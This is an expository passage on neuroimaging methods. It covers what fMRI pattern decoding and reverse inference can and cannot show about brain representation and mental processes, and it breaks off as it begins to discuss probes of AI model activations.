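Researchers using fMRI measure voxels rather than individual neurons, and their main tool for finding information in them is *pattern decoding*, or multivariate pattern analysis. They train a classifier to infer from a brain scan what a person was seeing, remembering or planning. If the classifier succeeds, the scanned region must contain some information that distinguishes the possibilities. Success doesn't show that the region represents what the researcher had in mind, or that the brain uses the information.

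### How pattern decoding works

Suppose a person in a scanner sees 160 striped patches, half tilted left and half tilted right, in eight runs of 20. The researcher chooses a region, such as 100 voxels of the primary visual cortex (V1), and estimates how strongly each voxel responded on each trial. Each trial then gives a list of 100 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 100 axes.

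Next the researcher sets aside one run as the test set and trains a linear classifier on the other seven. The classifier multiplies each voxel's response by a weight, adds up the results and labels the trial "left" if the total is above a threshold and "right" if it is below. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold to separate the two kinds of training trial as well as possible. The total is the same kind of weighted sum as the decision variable in models of choice probability, except that an algorithm picks the weights rather than the brain. The classifier then labels the 20 test trials. The researcher repeats the training and testing until each run has served once as the test set, and averages the eight accuracies.

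The test set is essential because a linear classifier with 100 weights and only 140 training trials can almost certainly separate those trials perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled. Holding out a whole run works better than holding out scattered trials because the BOLD signal changes slowly. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard note in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* that patterns from adjacent trials or the same run can look more alike than they should.

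A classifier that guessed would get about 80 of the 160 test trials right, and it would get 96 or more (60 percent) less than one time in a hundred. Most studies scan a group of people and test whether the classifier's average accuracy across them is above chance. "Decodable" therefore means that the classifier did better than guessing, sometimes only slightly better.

Older fMRI analyses averaged all the voxels in a region, which hides any information in the pattern across them. In 2001 Haxby and colleagues analysed that pattern instead. They left out the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that many researchers regarded as a specialised module for faces, and could still tell from the surrounding cortex when people were looking at a face.

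### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the term *decoder's dictum* for the claim that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that the claim is false, though they find it in individual studies and in reviews by people who developed the decoding methods.

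Many decoding studies don't rely on the dictum. One team showed people objects at the edge of their vision and decoded the objects' shapes from the part of V1 that covers the centre of gaze. Signals from the eye could not have carried the shapes there directly, so the result is evidence of feedback from later areas. Decoding here traces where a signal has gone without implying that the brain uses it.

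Ritchie and colleagues object to the dictum because researchers rarely know what a classifier is relying on. This is true even for the striped patches. V1 encodes orientation in columns of neurons too narrow for an ordinary voxel to resolve. Each voxel may happen to include slightly more columns of one orientation than another. Or V1 may respond more strongly to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze, which would create a broad pattern across the whole region. Or the edges of the patches may produce the difference the classifier detects. The classifier would succeed in all three cases, but only the first explanation involves the columns.

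Motion is a more serious case, because anyone who used decoding accuracy to find where the brain judges motion would pick the wrong area. In a 2009 study, a classifier identified motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and 65 percent from MT+, the human counterpart of MT and its neighbours. Yet most neurons in MT+ are selective for direction, compared with fewer than half in V1, and Katz and colleagues' monkeys depended heavily on MT to judge motion. Later work found a broad directional bias in the responses of V1 and the areas next to it, but not in MT+. This bias probably explains why the classifier did better with V1.

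Failure to decode information from a scan is also unreliable evidence that the brain lacks it. Dubois and colleagues scanned macaques' face patches, areas that contain many face-selective neurons, and compared the scans with recordings from single neurons. In the patches nearest the front of the brain, single neurons strongly distinguished one individual's face from another's, but a classifier trained on the scans could not tell them apart.

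### Could another neuron read it?

Defenders of decoding insist on linear classifiers for a good reason. The retina's activity contains everything the visual system has to work with, so a powerful enough nonlinear classifier could in theory use it to tell cats from dogs. Nobody would conclude that the retina represents cats, because the classifier would be doing the work the rest of the visual system normally does. A linear classifier can only compute a weighted sum, which is roughly what one neuron can compute from its inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that if a linear classifier succeeds, a downstream neuron that received enough of the pattern could read the information too, so the information would at least be usable.

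They also explain that the test must use cats and dogs that weren't in the training photographs. A classifier trained to separate one photograph of a cat from one of a dog should succeed with new scans of the same two photographs almost anywhere in the visual system, because the pictures differ in so many ways. Adding more photographs doesn't solve this if the researcher trains and tests on the same ones. A classifier has so many adjustable weights that it could learn which pictures count as cats even from the retina's responses.

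The defence is fairly convincing about format when the data come from individual neurons and the classifier passes this test. It is weaker for voxels, but still has some force. If each voxel's response were the sum of its neurons' firing, a weighted sum of voxels would also be a weighted sum of neurons, and a neuron with the right connections could compute it. But the BOLD signal also reflects the input a region receives and the blood vessels that supply each voxel. The neuron would also need inputs from across the whole region in the right proportions, and nothing in the scan shows that such a neuron exists.

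Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are themselves "informationally greedy", meaning that they can pick up almost any difference between conditions. They conclude that decoding can't show that information is even usable. That is probably too strong when the classifier generalises to new stimuli and the recordings come from neurons. It seems about right for a typical fMRI study, which shows only that a weighted sum of voxels predicts the condition better than chance. Even a perfect defence of decoding would show only that the brain could use the information, not that it does, as unit B in the toy network shows.

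Generalising to new stimuli doesn't show what the decoded information is about. Gessell and colleagues imagine a neuroscientist who decodes from brain scans whether people are looking at living or non-living things. A second neuroscientist later finds the pictures and the scans but not the labels. By coincidence, every living thing in the set is small and every non-living thing is large, so she trains a classifier on size and gets an identical result from the same patterns. Pictures of large animals and small machines would help distinguish the two interpretations, but new pictures of small animals and large machines wouldn't, because they fit both.

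Gessell and colleagues go further and argue that some other overlapping category will always remain, however many experiments people run. This is true of any finite set of pictures, and the same problem applies to most of empirical science. The problem is more worrying in practice. Haxby and colleagues had decoded bottles, shoes and other objects from activity on the underside of the brain, and a decade later other researchers found that activity there also varied with an object's real-world size and whether it was animate.

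A decoder can also add information that isn't in the brain data. Some studies reconstruct the whole picture that a person was looking at, and many of them constrain the output to look like a natural image. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that the quality of the result then depends on both the brain data and the constraint. A sharp reconstruction therefore doesn't mean that the brain region encoded all the detail in it, because the constraint may have supplied some.

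### Why a decoder's weights mislead

Having decoded something, researchers naturally want to know which voxels made it possible, and a map of the classifier's weights seems to show this. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why it doesn't, using two measurement channels, which could be two voxels or two electrodes. Let s be the signal of interest and d a distractor, such as the heartbeat. The channels measure

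x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Suppose one channel measures s + d and a second measures only d, where s is +1 in one condition and −1 in the other, and d varies widely. If d is 5 on some trial, the first channel reads 6 or 4 depending on the condition, and the second reads 5 either way. Subtracting the second from the first recovers s exactly, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1. A map of these weights would highlight both channels, although the second doesn't depend on the condition.

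An empty channel can even get the larger weight. In another example, the first channel averages +1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, and the second averages 0 in both. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30 between them. The best linear weights are the inverse of the noise covariance matrix multiplied by the difference between the averages, which works out at

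w ∝ (0.15, 0.30) ∝ (1, 2)

So the channel with no signal gets twice the weight of the channel with all the signal. This weight is justified because, if the noise is Gaussian, using both channels raises accuracy from about 93 percent to 99 percent. A small weight can also be misleading. When two voxels are equally informative, the fitting procedure may give one a large weight and the other almost none.

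Haufe and colleagues offer a correction for linear classifiers. Multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, Σₓ, to get an *activation pattern*,

a ∝ Σₓw

Each entry of a is proportional to the covariance between one channel and the classifier's output. In the heartbeat example, if s has a variance of 1 and d a variance of 25, the calculation is

first channel: 26 × 1 + 25 × (−1) = 1
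second channel: 25 × 1 + 25 × (−1) = 0

and the empty channel disappears from the map. The second example also comes out correctly, with all of the pattern on the first channel. Researchers now use the correction with several kinds of recording. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond.

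The formula for choice correlation contains the same kind of product, with w as the brain's readout. Here w comes from the experimenter's classifier, so an activation pattern shows which channels vary with the classifier's output, not how much the brain relies on them.

Haufe and colleagues illustrate the danger of weight maps with a surgeon who consults one before deciding where to cut. An activation pattern would better show where the signal is, but relying on it might still be unsafe. If the brain itself subtracts the second channel from the first to remove the distractor, cutting out the tissue behind the second channel would let the distractor affect every decision, yet the activation pattern would show nothing there.

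### Comparing correct and incorrect trials

A person's answers depend on how their brain uses its own activity, so behaviour can provide evidence that decoding leaves out. In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people judging the shapes of objects and tested whether the activity patterns for different categories were more distinct when people answered correctly. They compared retinotopic cortex, whose areas preserve the layout of the visual field, with the lateral occipital complex (LOC), which responds strongly to the shapes of objects.

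The lateral occipital complex (LOC) and retinotopic cortex both contained information about category when Williams and colleagues analysed all the trials. In the LOC, the information was present on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. In retinotopic cortex, it was no stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones. The researchers concluded that the brain reads out only some of the patterns that a researcher can decode.

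The LOC result is what you would expect if people's answers depended on the pattern in the LOC, since a muddled pattern would then lead to mistakes. The retinotopic result shows at most that variation in retinotopic cortex didn't cause the mistakes. The LOC gets most of its visual information through that cortex, and a person who lost it could not do the task. If errors arise at a later stage of processing, an area can supply everything the decision needs and still look the same on correct and incorrect trials, as touch cortex did in Gardères and colleagues' mice.

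The LOC result has other explanations too. A brief lapse in attention may both weaken the pattern in the LOC and lead to a mistake, without the weak pattern causing the mistake. Arousal can affect scans in a similar way. *Task-related hemodynamic responses in human early visual cortex are modulated by task difficulty and behavioral performance* reports that responses in early visual cortex were larger on incorrect trials, especially easy ones, and, among correct trials, larger when people answered quickly. The researchers suspected that the sound signaling a wrong answer had startled people. A change in overall response can make patterns easier or harder to separate, so a classifier's accuracy could rise and fall with people's performance for reasons unrelated to the stimulus information.

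Error trials can be more informative when there are more than two possible answers. *The representation of object concepts across the brain* scanned monkeys as they chose among four options, and tested whether, on error trials, classifiers identified the object the monkey had seen or the one it wrongly chose. If a region's pattern matches the object seen, the mistake probably arose elsewhere. If it matches the choice, the region may have caused the mistake, or may have received the choice as feedback.

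### Distance from the boundary

Reaction times allow a finer comparison. A linear classifier draws a boundary through the space of voxel responses, and correctly classified trials vary in their distance from it. In the standard theory of perceptual decisions, evidence far from the boundary is strong and leads to a quick answer. Ritchie and Carlson therefore propose the *distance-to-bound* approach in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*. If the brain's own boundary resembles the classifier's, people should respond faster to objects whose patterns lie farther from it, giving a negative correlation between distance and reaction time.

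Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson used this idea to search the brain in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (2018). They took two existing sets of scans, each from 15 people. One group saw 92 objects on a white background, and the other saw 118 objects in natural scenes. Both groups did an unrelated task at the centre of the screen while in the scanner. The reaction times came from other people, recruited online. For each distinction, such as animate against inanimate, 50 of them sorted the same pictures.

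The researchers trained a classifier on each voxel together with its close neighbours, a method called a *searchlight*. At every location they measured the classifier's accuracy and, separately for each category, the correlation between distance and reaction time.

| Distinction | Voxels with above-chance decoding | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, 92 objects | 11,745 | 6,410, for animate objects only |
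| Animate or inanimate, 118 objects | 8,824 | 2,015, for animate objects only |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226, for faces only |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 154, for non-food objects only |

For three other distinctions (natural or artificial, tool or not, and transport or not), the researchers found neither.

The regions where animacy was linked to reaction time were about the same size in both sets of scans, roughly 51 and 54 cubic centimetres. Their voxel counts differ more because the voxels were 2 millimetres wide in the first set and 3 in the second. The regions where animacy could be decoded were larger, about 94 and 238 cubic centimetres. The second set covered the whole brain, including prefrontal areas where animacy was decodable but had no detectable link to reaction times. The share of voxels with a link grew from early to later areas in the ventral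 stream, the visual pathway along the underside of the brain, but shrank in the dorsal stream, which runs up into parietal cortex.

A link of this kind is better evidence than decoding alone because it could easily have failed. The training labels mark a dog and a starfish both as animate, with no information about which one people recognise faster. If a classifier succeeded through some quirk of the blood vessels, we would have no particular reason to expect its distances to put the pictures in the same order as people's reaction times. The scans and the reaction times came from different people, which rules out momentary arousal as a common cause. The decision itself can't have affected the scans either, because nobody in the scanner was deciding whether the objects were animate.

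But the method lacks choice probability's main safeguard, a fixed stimulus. The correlation is across pictures, so any property that makes a picture easy to recognise and also changes the brain's response will produce one. Grootswagers and colleagues mention size, colour and how typical an object is of its category. They also found correlations in V4 and the neighbouring area V3, partway along the visual pathway. They suggest that decision areas might read V4 directly, or that V4 might pass its pattern on to later areas that the decision reads. An area could also show the correlation because it receives a copy of a pattern that the brain uses somewhere else. Grootswagers and colleagues therefore claim only that the information is in a suitable format, and say that the critical test will need causal methods.

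The one-sided results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Distance should predict reaction time on both sides of the classifier's boundary, but it did so only for animate objects. People might look for signs of life and answer "inanimate" if they don't find any. Grootswagers and colleagues tested this with faces and bodies, neither of which is defined by lacking something, and again found a correlation on only one side. People may still have treated that task as "face or not". Either way, the brain probably doesn't use the classifier's symmetrical rule for these decisions.

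Reaction times can also help show when the brain uses category information. In the MEG study *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, distance from the classifier's decision boundary began to predict reaction time at about the time decoding was most accurate. This fits the idea that the brain uses category information when it is clearest, but the same timing could arise if distance and reaction time both depend on the picture.

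Ritchie and colleagues accept distance-to-bound as a promising approach, even though they reject simpler links between decoding and behaviour. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone experiences a visual illusion, but they don't think this means V1 represents the illusion, since early processing can affect behaviour through later processing. They regard a psychological model of how distances produce reaction times as stronger evidence, because the format of the activity then predicts behaviour. The V4 result suggests that this only partly solves their problem, because a pattern can have the right format in an area that affects behaviour only through later processing.

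### The same scans in three tasks

Information in a brain region can be relevant to one decision but not to another. Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* by comparing one set of brain scans with reaction times from three tasks. The scans came from 29 people who saw 60 photographs of beaches, canyons, forests, apartment buildings, bedrooms and highways while watching for a colour change at the centre of the screen. Other people did the three tasks, in which they judged whether each scene was man-made or natural, whether it belonged to a named category such as "beach", or whether a small cross in front of it was green or blue.

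The researchers could decode both kinds of scene category from early visual cortex, the LOC and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), a region that responds strongly to scenes. Distance predicted reaction time for both kinds of categorisation in early visual cortex and the LOC, but not in the PPA. This isn't evidence that the brain ignores the PPA, because the brain might use it for other tasks, such as navigation, or read it in a way that the classifier doesn't capture.

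A searchlight analysis showed that the two scene tasks depended on largely different places in the brain. Only 13 percent of the voxels linked to the man-made or natural judgement were also linked to the named categories. These shared voxels made up 2 percent of all those linked to the named categories. A single map of where the brain represents scenes would not have shown this difference.

Singer and colleagues also looked for the kind of visual information behind these links. They put the photographs through artificial neural networks trained to recognise scenes, and calculated distances from a boundary at several layers of each network. Intermediate layers generally accounted best for what the brain distances and the reaction times had in common. So the "man-made" information that helps people answer may be a set of shapes and textures that usually go with man-made scenes, and "man-made"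 may be only one of the descriptions that fit the brain pattern.

Some voxels in the right occipital cortex had the opposite correlation from the one the theory predicts. The more clearly their activity marked a scene as man-made or natural, the more slowly people made that judgement. The correlations for the coloured cross task also tended to be the reverse of those for the man-made or natural task. Singer and colleagues interpret these reversals as information about the scene interfering with the task. This makes sense for the cross task, where the scene is only a distraction. The correct answer in that task is a colour, so people can't be reading it from the scene patterns, even though those patterns correlate with their speed. A correlation between a decoded pattern and behaviour can therefore reflect an influence on the decision even when the pattern's content is not the evidence for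 it.

### Changing a decoded pattern

Grootswagers and colleagues suggest following up their maps with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic pulse to disturb a patch of cortex through the skull. This could show that people need the area for the task, but the pulse can't produce a chosen pattern of activity there, so the method has the same limitations as silencing an area in a monkey.

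*Decoded neurofeedback* comes closer to writing in a pattern. A classifier scores a person's brain activity during the scan, and the researcher rewards them when the score rises, often without telling them what it measures. If they learn to produce the pattern and their perception then changes as the decoded content would predict, this is causal evidence of a kind that reaction times can't provide. However, the reward depends only on the score, and many patterns can produce the same score. With Haufe and colleagues' two channels, a person could raise the score by increasing the first channel, which contains the signal, or by reducing the second, which contains only the heartbeat.

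## When can a mental process be inferred from brain activity?

In a decoding study, the researcher chooses the pictures and so knows what the person in the scanner was looking at. Many other imaging studies have no such record to check their conclusions against. For example, a brain region becomes active while people do a task, and the researcher concludes that the task made them afraid because the same region was active in earlier studies of fear. Concluding that a mental process took place because a brain region or pattern was active is called *reverse inference*.

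Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of inferring mental processes from brain activity and admitted that his own papers did it too. Most papers used such inferences informally to explain unexpected activity, but some rested their main conclusion on them. In one study, people playing an economic game could punish partners who had cheated them. Part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, became active when they did, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum when rats nursed pups than after a dose of cocaine, and concluded that nursing was more rewarding.

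### The form of the argument

Ordinary imaging experiments support *forward inference*, which predicts brain activity from a mental process. For example, if people are processing language, area Z will be active. Reverse inference concludes from brain activity that a mental process is occurring.

1. If process X is taking place, area Z is active.
2. Area Z is active.
3. Therefore process X is taking place.

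If mental process X activates brain area Z, it doesn't follow that X is taking place whenever Z is active, because something else could have activated Z. Assuming otherwise is a mistake called affirming the consequent. The inference would be valid if Z were active only during X, but few brain regions are that specialised.

Poldrack always thought reverse inference had some value despite this, since scientists reason from effects to probable causes all the time. In a later post, *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), he objected to peer reviewers who dismiss papers for committing "the reverse inference fallacy", and regretted that authors probably blamed him for the phrase. He had wanted researchers to ask how much support a reverse inference provides, which is a question about probability.

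### Selectivity and the prior

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of process X once area Z has turned out to be active:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the *prior*, the probability of the process given the task but before anyone looks at the scan. P(Z | X) is how often the area is active when the process takes place, and P(Z | not X) is how often it is active when the process doesn't. The theorem is easier to use with odds:

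odds of X after the scan = odds of X before the scan × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The last ratio, the *Bayes factor*, measures the area's *selectivity* for the process. It is 1 if the area is equally likely to be active with or without the process.

Poldrack illustrates Bayes' theorem with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days, there are clouds on 30 percent, and it never rains without clouds. Clouds then have a Bayes factor of 8 for rain, but only two in three cloudy days are rainy. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, the same Bayes factor would give a cloudy day only a 7 percent chance of rain. A forecaster who knew only that rain always comes with clouds could not work out the chance of rain on a cloudy day in either place. Similarly, a brain researcher who relies on forward inference knows what activity a mental process produces, but can't work out from that alone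 how likely the process is when the activity appears.

### Broca's area and language

Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe associated with language, is probably the best-known example of a brain region with a specific function. Poldrack used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, to test how well activity in the area indicates language processing. At the time, BrainMap held 3,222 experimental comparisons, each contrasting brain activity in two conditions. He counted the comparisons that reported activity within a 20-millimetre-wide cube around a point in Broca's area. Earlier work had linked that point to both the sounds and the meanings of words.

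| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is 0.191/0.085, or about 2.3. If a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a task involves language, activity in the cube raises that probability to 69 percent. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

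A prior of 50 percent is also usually too high, because people mostly turn to reverse inference when the task wasn't designed to involve the process. From a prior of 10 percent, the same activity raises the probability only to 20 percent. Most of the comparisons in the database that activated the cube (199 of 365) had nothing to do with language. The absence of activity is even weaker evidence, lowering a prior of 50 percent only to 47 percent.

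Activity in a smaller region gives stronger evidence. The Bayes factor rises to 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and falls to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Broca's area as researchers usually draw it has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so a paper that reports only "activity in Broca's area" gives evidence near the weak end of this range. Poldrack also suggests looking at several regions together. Three regions with a Bayes factor of 2.3 each would give a combined factor of about 12, which is strong evidence, but only if their activity were independent once you knew whether the process was taking place. Regions that tend to become active together add much less evidence, for the same reason that pooling neurons adds less information when they share noise.

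### Love, disgust and the insula

In September 2011 the *New York Times* published *You Love Your iPhone. Literally*, an article by the branding consultant Lindstrom (2011). Lindstrom had scanned the brains of eight men and eight women while they heard or watched an iPhone ringing and vibrating. The most striking result, according to the article, was a "flurry" of activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, which Lindstrom linked to love and compassion. Lindstrom concluded that the volunteers loved their phones rather than being addicted to them.

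Forty-five neuroscientists signed a reply, which Poldrack (2011) posted in full as *NYT Letter to the Editor*. They wrote that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that in studies of decision-making it is associated with negative emotions more often than positive ones. Because the insula is active so often, its activity is limited evidence of love, even if love always activates it. By Bayes' theorem, P(X | Z) can't be more than P(X)/P(Z), so activity in a region that is active a third of the time can at most triple the probability of any mental process. Someone who gave love a 10 percent chance before the scan should give it at most 30 percent afterwards.

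The one-third figure may be a little high for this purpose. In slides for a talk, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack reports that the most frequently active voxels in the insula are active in up to 20 percent of studies. A whole region will be active more often than any one voxel in it, which could explain the difference. At 20 percent, activity could multiply the prior probability of love by five, but only if love always activated that exact spot.

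The slides also include an earlier *New York Times* article, from 2007, about voters looking at photographs of presidential candidates. This time, insula activity was taken as a sign of disgust with John Edwards. The slides also list craving as a possible cause of insula activity, which would have supported the conclusion about addiction that Lindstrom rejected.

### Comparing two named processes

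The prior probability of a mental process is often the hardest part of the inference to defend, and some philosophers would leave it out. Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022), in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe one such proposal by Edouard Machery. The researcher compares two processes, X and Y, by reporting only the ratio P(Z | X)/P(Z | Y), where Z is the observed brain activity. If a region is active in 60 percent of memory tasks and 20 percent of attention tasks, its activity favours memory over attention by a factor of 3, regardless of the prior.

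Comparing language with a named rival, such as music, also avoids a weakness in the Broca's area calculation. In that calculation, "not language" means whatever else researchers had happened to study and enter into BrainMap. If they had entered more experiments on music and fewer on pain, the 8.5 percent might have been quite different, although nothing about the brain would have changed.

But you can't decide what to believe from a ratio of 3 alone. If memory was a hundred times less likely than attention before the scan, it is still about 33 times less likely afterward. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze, 2022) argues that a broadly similar approach can at least guide beliefs about which of two hypotheses is more credible. Both hypotheses may still be wrong. Even if Lindstrom had shown that the insula responds more to love than to addiction, the volunteers could instead have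 been startled by a ringing phone.

Reverse inference seems best suited to experiments that compare two serious theories. Del Pinal and Nathan (2013) defend it on roughly these grounds, as a way to choose between competing accounts of the mechanism behind a mental function. For such cases, Henson (2006) instead recommends looking for qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain in conditions where the theories disagree. This test doesn't require the researcher to assign a process to a region.

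### What the task already tells the researcher

Both the prior and the Bayes factor depend on the task. Suppose a region is active 60 percent of the time when process X takes place and 30 percent of the time when it doesn't, averaged over every kind of experiment. The Bayes factor is 2. But in one task, most of the other things that activate the region may never happen, so it is active only 5 percent of the time without X. The Bayes factor for that task is 12, and activity raises a prior of 50 percent to 92 percent.

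Florian Hutzler used this point to argue that reverse inference is less of a problem than critics had claimed. Poldrack accepts the analysis but objects that researchers rarely have earlier data from the same task, and that they mostly use reverse inference where they don't know what to expect. To get the 5 percent figure, someone must already have run the task many times and known by some other means when X was happening.

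Behaviour can sometimes help confirm a mental process inferred from brain activity. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people considering moral dilemmas, some of them "personal", such as pushing a man off a bridge to save several others, and some impersonal. They inferred from differences in activity in several brain regions that personal dilemmas engage emotion more. They also found that people took longer to call an action appropriate than inappropriate when the dilemma was personal, and the reverse when it was impersonal. Poldrack counts this as converging evidence, provided the slow answers reflect emotional conflict. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) is much more critical of the scan evidence, citing Klein's argument that the regions take part in so many processes that their activity is "an extremely weak test" of the theory.

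### What databases can and can't supply

*NeuroSynth*, which Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues introduced in 2011, automatically measures selectivity across the whole brain. It collects the coordinates of reported activity from published papers, along with the terms each paper uses often. For any voxel and any term, such as "pain", it compares how often papers with and without the term report activity there. By the time Calzavarini and Cevolani wrote, the database covered more than 14,000 studies.

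In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used the Neurosynth database to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, is "selective for pain". They compared pain with executive control, conflict and salience at eight points in the region, and pain had the highest z-score at every point. But a z-score measures how confident you can be that an association isn't zero, so even a weak association can have a high z-score in a large database.

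Yarkoni, in *Still not selective* (2015), replied that nothing in NeuroSynth supported the claim. The site's probabilities assume that every term has a prior of 50 percent, but only 3.5 percent of the studies mention pain. One value Yarkoni gives for pain in the dACC is 85 percent, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7 and would raise a prior of 3.5 percent to only 17 percent. When Yarkoni used the actual frequencies, the probability of pain was no higher than 10 percent in most of the dACC. A better guess for a study that activated the region was "motor", a term that occurs in about 18 percent of studies. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018) reports that when other researchers sorted the studies by hand, a study with dACC activity had a 12 percent probability of being about pain, the same as for emotion or memory and less than the 19 percent for attention.

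Frequencies in the literature aren't good priors either, as Yarkoni admits. They reflect what researchers choose to study, and pain may be far more or less common in daily life than in scanners. Yarkoni and his opponents were also partly answering different questions. You need the posterior probability, which includes the prior, to judge what a particular person is probably experiencing, but the Bayes factor to judge which hypothesis the activity supports most. Pain can have a higher Bayes factor than "motor" and still be less probable. Calzavarini and Cevolani point out that neuroscientists use both measures without discussing the choice, and they think Yarkoni is too pessimistic about reverse inference. But Yarkoni seems to be right about the phrase "selective for pain". It suggests that you could look at the dACC and conclude that somebody is in pain, and no reasonable prior makes that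 safe for a task that wasn't expected to hurt.

A bigger database doesn't settle what its labels refer to. NeuroSynth counts words, so a paper can count towards "pain" even if none of its participants felt pain. BrainMap uses labels for broad domains, such as "cognition" and "emotion", and for types of task, and *Comprehensive investigation of predictive processing* (2024) draws on both for a reverse inference. Neither kind of label records a mental process. A researcher who infers "language processing" from "language task" has to assume that the task engages that process and that the other tasks don't.

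That assumption affects the Bayes factor. People may silently name the pictures in a memory test, which is language processing in a task that the database labels as memory. Suppose a fifth of Poldrack's "other" comparisons involved hidden language processing of this kind, and activated the cube as often as the language comparisons did. The rate for comparisons without language would then be 5.8 percent instead of 8.5, and the Bayes factor would be 3.3 instead of 2.3. Other labelling errors could lower the Bayes factor. Poldrack called in 2006 for a detailed *cognitive ontology*, an agreed list of mental processes and their relations, and Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) describe efforts to build one with tools from biomedical informatics. Such a list would make the labels finer and more consistent, but experimenters would still have to show which processes each task engages.

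### Trained decoders

A classifier trained on whole-brain patterns can identify a mental process more accurately than activity in any single region can, and researchers can check its accuracy on scans that weren't used to train it. NeuroSynth has a classifier that takes two or more terms and picks the one that best fits a map of brain activity. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) trains decoders on public collections of brain images in the hope of giving reverse inference a firmer basis.

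Inferring a mental process with a trained classifier is better than relying on a researcher's memory of the literature, because the classifier's error rate can be measured. But the inference still depends on how common the mental process is among the people tested. If a classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of scans from people in pain and 90 percent from people who aren't, and 3.5 percent of the people it is used on are in pain, only about a quarter of those it flags will be in pain. The classifier can also choose only among the labels it was trained on, and it will pick one even when none applies. These limits matter more as people consider using brain data outside the laboratory. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), which deals with legal and other social uses, notes that a conclusion about someone's mental state is only as accurate as the learned patterns behind it.

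### Reverse inference since 2024

Researchers now routinely cite the problem of reverse inference, and many respond by running their results through a database. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (2026) is typical. It combines earlier imaging studies of moral tasks, mentions the problem, and uses NeuroSynth to find the terms whose maps correlate best with its own. For the activity common to both kinds of moral task, the researchers selected "theory mind", "mental states", "mentalizing" and "moral" from the top 20 terms.

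This is more disciplined than picking a label from memory, but a correlation between two maps does not give the probability that a mental process occurred, and the final selection still relied partly on judgement. The term "moral" is also less informative than it looks, because NeuroSynth builds its map for the word from papers that use it often, and some of those are probably the same studies of moral judgement that went into the new map.

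People also still make the informal version of this inference. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025), a guide to a portable method that measures blood oxygen with light, warns against it. Fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, so an active amygdala doesn't show that someone is afraid. The guide describes a similar temptation to treat activity in part of the prefrontal cortex as a measure of mental effort.

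Calzavarini and Cevolani think much of the current use of these inferences is harmless because researchers are looking for hypotheses to test. In one of their examples, a BrainMap analysis linked part of the premotor cortex, an area known for its role in planning movements, to long-term memory, imagining scenes and telling lies. The researchers suggested that the region might handle sequences of any kind. This would be a very weak conclusion, but it gives researchers a hypothesis to test in the next experiment, and if it is wrong, they have wasted only that experiment.

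### Which process, and does the brain use it?

Reverse inference is a different mistake from the decoder's dictum. A classifier can read the tilt of stripes from V1 without showing that the brain uses that information. In the phone study, it is unclear which process the activity in the insula indicates, and the same uncertainty arises when researchers label the features inside an AI model.

In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) distinguishes *predictive* reverse inference, which treats brain activity as a reliable sign of a process, from *functional* reverse inference, which treats the activity as the mechanism that carries the process out. Weiskopf argues that many decoding studies make functional claims on evidence that supports only predictive ones. If a region were active whenever a person was in pain and at no other time, you could infer pain from its activity with complete confidence,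 even if the activity were only a by-product.

Monkeys clearly use the visual area MT to judge motion, but MT neurons also respond to moving dots when the monkey has no decision to make. Someone who saw only the activity of these neurons could not tell whether the monkey was judging the motion or just viewing it.

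## Do AI models use what probes find in them?

A probe decodes information from an AI model's activations, much as a pattern classifier decodes it from a brain scan. In both cases, successful decoding doesn't show that the system uses the information. Researchers with fMRI data have mostly had to look for evidence of use in people's errors and reaction times. Those who study AI models can test for use directly, because they can record every activation exactly, rerun the same input repeatedly and overwrite any activation.

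### What a linear probe measures

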